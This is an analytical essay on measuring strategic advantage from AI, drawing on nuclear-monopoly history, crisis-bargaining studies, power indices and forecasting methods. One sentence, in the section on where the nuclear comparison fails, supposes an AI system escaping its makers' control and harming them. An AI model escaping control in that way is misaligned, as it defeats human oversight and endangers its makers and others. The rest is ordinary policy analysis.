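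The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In 1947 the United States had at most a few dozen atomic bombs and few aircraft that could deliver them, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. An AI leader could be in a similar position if it had designed a superior weapon but made only a few.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government did not follow this advice, and it overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. That mistake supports Arnold's doubts about detection, since an advance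 in AI software may not need the mines, reactors and large factories that a nuclear programme does, and so could be even harder to detect.

### Whether nuclear superiority helps states compel

One monopoly is too little evidence to show whether states with superior weapons win disputes, so political scientists have studied many cases. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do not help states force others to change their behaviour. But Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue, found that the side with more nuclear weapons usually does better in a crisis.

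| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 military threats meant to force a change, 1918 to 2001 | 20 crises between nuclear powers since 1945, giving 52 observations |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | The side with the larger arsenal and the side with the smaller one |
| Success | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | 54% for the larger arsenal, 15% for the smaller |

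The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. In Kroenig's study, a country can win a crisis by defending what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only threats that demand a change. In many of their cases, a nuclear-armed country threatened a much weaker one over an issue where nobody would expect a nuclear attack. It is possible that nuclear weapons rarely help a country compel others, but that a larger arsenal still helps when both sides have them.

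Both datasets have weaknesses. Kroenig counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so his 52 observations come from 26 pairs. The better-armed side won in 14 pairs and the other side in four, a large difference but one based on a small number of related cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data omit cases in which a country gave way before anyone threatened it. If nuclear powers often win without making a threat, the data understate their influence. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically and got the same result, but no correction can fully recover cases that left no record.

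They also disagree about why threats work. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks in a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat succeeds when the state making it could take what it wants by force, or could punish the other side without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they are useless for capturing territory intact and using them would have severe consequences for the state that did so.

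The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits either account. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba and could have invaded. It also made a concession, secretly agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, AI might be more effective than nuclear weapons for compelling others. Cheap drones could help an army seize territory, and a cyberattack could punish a government with little harm to the attacker. Kroenig's reasoning applies less well to AI because it depends on the better-armed side having less to lose if things go wrong, and an AI system that escaped its makers' control could harm the leader as much as anyone.

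Unlike nuclear weapons, AI earns money from customers abroad, who would lose access to it if a rival destroyed the leader's data centres. A German manufacturer that runs its factories on American models would want its government to oppose such an attack. Selling AI widely could therefore protect a leader in a way that a nuclear arsenal cannot, although it also helps others to catch up.

The greatest difference is that a leader in AI could gain an advantage without threatening anybody. If its economy outgrew the others, as Davidson imagines, neither dataset would include the change, because nobody would have made a demand or started a crisis. Rivals might still try to stop the leader. In Fearon's argument, a declining state acts because it expects worse terms later, and this applies whether the leader's new strength comes from weapons or trade.

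The United States overtook Britain economically without the two going to war, but the change took decades. In Powell's model, whether war is worthwhile depends on how much power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. If they bargain once a year, a shift of 40 percentage points over forty years is one point a year, which would justify a war only if it destroyed less than about 1% of what was in dispute. The same shift over two years is 20 points a year, which would justify a war that destroyed almost 17%.

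## Why strategic advantage from AI is hard to measure

A government that fears a rival's AI needs to know how much power is shifting and how fast. It can count the rival's chips, but it has no standard way to measure how much those chips help the rival achieve its goals.

Dahl faced a simple form of this problem when he compared his power as a teacher with that of the New Haven police. He could get each of ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from staying too long. Dahl succeeded more often, but he and the police influenced different people in different matters. He thought nobody could say which had more power without an arbitrary rule for weighing students against drivers.

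### Comparing unlike successes

Dahl's measure M, the difference an actor makes to the chance of an outcome, can rank two actors only if their means, their targets and the responses they seek are comparable. He concluded that there was no general test of comparability, so researchers have to decide what is comparable based on the question they are studying. For example, winning over 49 senators on federal aid to education is clearly different from winning over 49 undergraduates, but there is no formula for how many undergraduates are equivalent to one senator.

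He criticised a well-known study of a southern American city on these grounds. The researcher had asked local leaders which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a community project, and concluded that a small group ran the city. If the researcher had asked separately about taxes, schools and attracting industry, he might have found three different groups.

Dahl and two colleagues avoided this mistake when they ranked 34 senators by their apparent influence between 1946 and 1954. They made one ranking for foreign policy and another for tax and economic policy. Warren Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but was near the bottom on taxes. Eugene Millikin came second on taxes and was in the lowest group on foreign policy. Only three senators were in the top group on both.

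The same difficulty arises with countries. Suppose A and B can use AI to raise their chances of success in three contests by these invented amounts:

| Contest | A's M | B's M |
|---|---|---|
| Defending networks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Winning adoption of its technical standards | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Extracting a trade concession | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

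The ranking depends on how the contests are weighted, as Baldwin's objection to totals implies. If the remaining weight is split equally between the other two contests, B moves ahead when the weight on defence falls below about 27%.

Equal weighting still involves a judgment, because the averages depend on how the analyst divides up the contests. If the analyst splits the trade concession into one on goods and one on services, and keeps the same scores for each, the averages over four contests are 0.25 for A and 0.28 for B. B is now ahead, although neither country's abilities have changed.

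### Definitions that disagree

Defining power formally still requires judgement. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compared five mathematical definitions, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings among them.

Suppose three countries have an equal say in setting an AI standard, and none can influence how the others vote. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik defined power as a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, so each country has a third of the power. By Dahl's definition, each has zero power over the others. Both answers are correct, because Shapley and Shubik's definition is about control of the result and Dahl's is about control of people.

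Even two measures of control over results can disagree. Riker gives the example of three voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes, who need a simple majority and join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. Shapley and Shubik's measure credits only the voter who completes the majority, while an alternative that Riker constructs credits everyone in the coalition at that moment.

| Votes held | Share of power if only the last to join counts | Share of power if every member counts |
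|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 43% |
| 49 | 17% | 29% |
| 1 | 17% | 29% |

By either method, the voter with 49 votes has no more power than the voter with one, because each can win only by joining the largest voter. Counting votes would make the first seem far more powerful than the second. Counting chips could mislead in the same way if a country's advantage depends on whether a group of countries needs its cooperation.

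Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. Dahl's definition treats a cause as a recipe, something A can do to make B respond. Shapley and Shubik's is closer to a full explanation of the result, including everyone whose action was needed. Riker was tempted to abandon the concept of power, but instead asked scholars to specify which kind of cause they meant. The recipe is what someone needs when advising a government on whether to threaten a chip embargo. A historian explaining why a standard won needs the fuller account, because a threat may be one cause among several.

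### What the record leaves out

M compares what happens when A acts with what would have happened otherwise, but analysts can observe only the first in any one case. Several European governments joined the Pax Silica supply-chain agreement in the week before Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Suppose the controls made the chance of joining 90%. Analysts would see the same signatures whether the chance without the controls was 20%, which makes M 0.7, or 80%, which makes M 0.1.

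Dahl's study of the Senate had the same problem, because roll calls record votes for and against a bill but not what the Senate would have done if a senator had stayed out. Dahl and his colleagues therefore compared how often bills passed when a senator voted for them with how often they passed when the senator voted against them. Dahl saw that this measure would give a high score to a "chameleon", a senator who guesses which side will win and joins it. A country that always backs the AI standard it expects to succeed would look influential for the same reason.

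Comparing similar cases can help, but the analyst needs many of them. Suppose AI raises a government's success rate in a certain kind of dispute from 30% to 50%. The analyst would need about 46 disputes with the AI and 46 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. Governments have had far fewer disputes over access to AI models, and those differ in many other ways.

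The disputes that do occur are also unrepresentative, as they were in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of military threats. For example, a leader in AI might want something on 100 issues. On 60 of them, the other side expects to lose and gives way quietly. The remaining 40 become open disputes, and the leader wins 20 of them. A researcher who studies only the open disputes would find a success rate of 50%, although the leader got its way on 80 of the 100 issues.

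The error can also go the other way. If the leader had 50 other aims that it never pursued because it expected to fail, its true success rate would be 80 out of 150, or 53%. Without knowing how many issues each side dropped before they became open disputes, a researcher cannot tell whether the open disputes make the leader look too weak or too strong.

Measuring success also requires knowing what a government wanted. Officials often leave this vague, which lets them call nearly any result a success by choosing the aim afterwards. American chip controls could be meant to slow China's armed forces, preserve a commercial lead or give Washington something to trade away. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025 as part of a bargain over magnets, the controls served the third aim but became less useful for the other two.

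States also conceal or exaggerate their strength, as Fearon noted, which distorts even the evidence about their resources. Analysts probably underestimate capabilities that depend on surprise, such as knowledge of undisclosed flaws in a rival's software, and overestimate those that depend on reputation.

### Tests of general power indices

Political scientists have long tried to measure national power in general, and they have enough history to test the results. Their most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on international conflict. It averages a country's share of the world total in six things:

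- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military spending
- military personnel

The Composite Index of National Capability gives equal weight to six measures: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. Three of the six count people, and city dwellers are counted twice. In 2007 China scored about 0.20 and the United States about 0.14, though few specialists would have said China was stronger.

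Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such measures overrate poor countries with large populations, because they count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to feed, govern and protect its people. He proposed multiplying a country's output by its output per person. Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, ten years after Britain and France had defeated China in the Second Opium War, show the difference:

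| | Output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Output per person | Product, with Britain at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100 | $3,190 | 1 |
| China | 190 | $530 | 0.31 |

China had almost twice Britain's output but less than a third of Britain's score on Beckley's measure, so the measure fits the outcome of the war much better than output does. Beckley also found that his measure correctly identified the winners of past disputes and wars more often than CINC did.

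But his formula relies on a strong assumption about weights. If AI doubled a country's output while its population stayed the same, its score would quadruple. It is hard to say whether the country would then be four times as powerful or only twice as powerful.

Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested the standard measure more severely in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019). Scholars usually compare two countries with the capability ratio:

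capability ratio = A's CINC score / (A's CINC score + B's CINC score)

With the 2007 figures, China's ratio against the United States would be 0.59. Carroll and Kenkel tested how well this ratio predicts which side wins a military dispute or whether it ends in a stalemate. They scored each prediction by the probability it had given to the actual result, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. They compared these predictions with a forecast that gave every dispute the same odds, based only on how often each result occurs.

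The capability ratio reduced the penalty by only about 1%. Carroll and Kenkel then trained machine-learning models to weight and combine the same underlying data, which reduced the penalty by about 20%. The raw figures evidently contain useful information that a simple average loses, but even the better method left most of the uncertainty.

This test may understate the ratio's value a little. If very weak countries usually avoid disputes with very strong ones, the remaining disputes are those in which capability is least decisive, as in the example of the 100 issues. That wouldn't justify using the ratio to predict disputes, but it would mean that the test doesn't measure how much capability matters in world politics as a whole.

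### Indices of AI power

An index of national AI strength has all of these problems, and there is much less history to test it against. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Singapore came first with 0.80, Denmark second with 0.78 and the United States third with 0.77.

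The IMF's choices are reasonable for its purpose, which was to measure how ready economies were to adopt AI. But none of the index's four parts counts AI chips or frontier models, so it doesn't show which countries could threaten others. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which includes research, notable models and private investment, put the United States far ahead for 2023, with about 70 points to China's 40. It also lets users change the weights, which makes the choice of weights visible, but users still have to decide which outcome they are trying to measure.

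Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a measure meant specifically for national power. It has four parts: a country's total AI compute, and its number of frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. They compare models to combat aircraft, where a small fleet of the latest generation can beat a larger fleet of much older planes. They call the measure notional and give no weights for combining its parts.

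Adding the three counts of models together would implicitly weight the models by generation. A model in the newest generation would count three times because it belongs to all three groups, one from the two generations before would count twice, and an older one would count once. A country with one new model would then score the same as a country with three obsolete ones, which is odd if the obsolete models would lose to the new one, as obsolete aircraft would.

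Clancy and Naugle also assume that a country's total compute determines its national power in AI. A country with more compute therefore scores higher by definition, regardless of how its disputes turn out, so their measure can't be used to test whether compute produces power.

A country's "sovereign" share, the fraction of the compute it uses that it also owns, helps separate how much AI the country has from how much it controls. A country that uses ten units of compute and owns four has a share of 40%. An ally with a low share could lose much of its AI in a quarrel with its supplier. The share alone doesn't measure the harm, which also depends on how fast the ally could replace the compute it lost.

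A country's score can also change because the method of measurement changes. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models do slightly worse on tests that Artificial Analysis added to its scoring. An index of national power that used the company's scores would have recorded a shift towards the United States on the day the company added those tests.

### Talent, electricity and data

In December 2026 Qian examined the advantages that people in Washington most often credit to China. Many of them expect China to catch up, although tests keep putting its models months behind. Qian attributes this expectation to three kinds of mistake: treating the government's plans as achievements, resources as usable capabilities, and a few striking examples as typical of the whole country.

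Talent is one source of strategic advantage that is hard to measure. Most Chinese researchers in America have stayed there, although commentators cite a few prominent returnees, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, as signs of a wider movement. Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. An index might therefore credit China's education system with many researchers who work in the United States. Chinese laboratories are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

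CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) gives talent a larger role and describes a contest increasingly fought over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. This view has some merit, since good engineers can make up for some missing chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* notes that DeepSeek and others have trained powerful models with a fraction of their American rivals' compute.

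The same article, however, quotes a Shanghai investor who worries that talent will follow computing power out of China. Dan Wang, writing in The Freedom Frequency, says that Chinese researchers move to America partly because they get more compute there. If so, talent depends partly on compute, and an index that gave a quarter of its weight to each would count some of the effect of American chips twice.

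Electricity is a clearer case of a resource that China, for want of chips, can't yet use fully. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. A rough formula for the limit that chips impose is:

usable compute = the smaller of what the chips can do and what the power supply can run

Suppose a country has chips that need one gigawatt and power stations that could supply ten. Doubling the number of chips would double its usable compute, but doubling the power supply would add none. An index that sums points for chips and points for electricity would raise the country's score equally in both cases.

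Heffernan takes the opposite view in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. He believes energy will decide the contest. He notes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2025, and that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together and using more electricity. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres could be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

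For now, his own figures support Qian. He estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. China also has other chips, but Huawei's output could evidently grow several times over before power became the main limit. He also cites an estimate that working chips make up only 26% of output on the relevant production line at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yao, one of the returnees Qian mentions, similarly said in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) that China had strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure, and that its main bottlenecks were chip production and software.

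Heffernan could still be right about a later period. If China solved its manufacturing problems while American companies waited years for grid connections, the smaller number in the formula would be chips in China and power in the United States. Qian's claim covers only the period in which the United States might slow its AI research, so it could hold even if electricity mattered later.

Data is the third supposed advantage. China's government collects a great deal of it, and Chinese companies hold data that foreigners cannot access. But Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies such as WeChat's owner also keep their data from Chinese competitors. Qian concludes that laboratories in both countries start by training on largely the same, mostly Western, text.

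The first stage of training also matters less than it did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, estimates that this stage took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. The share for later training, in which a model practises particular skills, rose from about 5% to a projected 55%. Later training requires specialised tasks and examples, which Chinese laboratories often still have to buy. Camera footage of a million street corners would help little in teaching a model to repair software but might be valuable for a surveillance system, so a measure of data again needs to specify the use.

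A broader objection to Qian's standard is that Americans judge the AI race by their own preferred criteria, as an article in American Affairs argues. The article argues that China became a peer competitor by selling good-enough products at very low prices and cornering the market, and that it could do the same with AI. If so, a country could trail at the frontier for years and still gain influence over customers who depend on its cheaper models.

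This objection does not show that the claims about talent, electricity and data are right, since even a cheap model needs chips to run. But it does limit what follows from Qian's argument, because a resource that will not help China overtake the best American model might still help it sell robots to Brazil or run its own hospitals better.

### Forecasts with and without the resource

Some analysts avoid a single ranking. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa distinguishes races for frontier capability, adoption at home and adoption abroad. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discusses how the two countries' strategies and ambitions differ, which is another reason not to judge them against the same goal. Separate rankings are an improvement, but they still describe only resources and use, and a measure of advantage also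 has to include how others respond.

One workable method is to ask forecasters a specific question whose outcome can be checked, such as whether a named country's parliament will adopt the American standard for testing AI models by the end of 2028. Forecasters give two probabilities, one if Washington offers the country priority access to the best American models and one if it does not. If they say 55% and 40%, their estimate of M is the difference, 0.15.

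The two forecasts need careful wording because Washington is more likely to offer access to friendly countries, which might have adopted the standard anyway. A forecaster who hears that a country got the offer may raise the probability of adoption just because the offer suggests the country is friendly. The difference between the forecasts would then overstate the offer's effect. In principle, asking forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides who gets the offer removes this problem.

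Real lotteries would be better where possible. A company without enough compute to serve every applicant, as may have been the case for Anthropic with Mythos, could assign some places at random among equally suitable applicants, then compare how many serious intrusions those with and without access suffered. This would measure how much the model helps defend networks, but not whether access influences governments.

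ChinaTalk uses the same kind of comparison to estimate how far behind China would be if it could not follow American laboratories. But the result is a difference in capability, and someone would still have to estimate how the extra months of lag would affect a particular dispute.

Once the deadline passes, anyone can score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, takes the square of the error:

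score = (probability given − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the parliament adopts the standard after an offer, a forecast of 55% scores 0.20 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04. Nobody can then score the forecast of what the parliament would have done without an offer from Washington. Over many questions, though, some offers will go ahead and others will not, and forecasters who score well in both groups earn some trust in their estimates of how much an offer changes the odds.

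The same forecasting scores can test whether an AI index is useful. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters data on each country's output, trade and armed forces, and give one group the country's AI ranking as well. If the group with the ranking had an average score of 0.18 on 200 questions and the other group had 0.20, the ranking would have reduced the error by 10%. If the scores were the same, the ranking would not have helped forecasters answer those questions, even if its makers had counted chips carefully.

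Scoring forecasts is slow, and forecasters may share the same mistaken ideas about AI. Publishing a forecast can also change the result, since a government that reads that it is likely to give way may look for another supplier. To avoid this, researchers can keep some forecasts sealed until the deadline. There will never be enough cases to score forecasts of rare events such as a major war.

The results are most useful as a profile, with a row for each contest and a range that admits how uncertain each estimate is. For country A in the invented example, it might look like this:

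| Contest | Chance of success with its AI | Chance without it | M | Plausible range of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending networks | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Winning adoption of its standards | 50% | 30% | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Extracting a trade concession | 35% | 25% | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

A cyber agency could use the top row to argue for more compute, but the same compute might not help a trade minister at all in the coming talks, and could even make the other side more stubborn.
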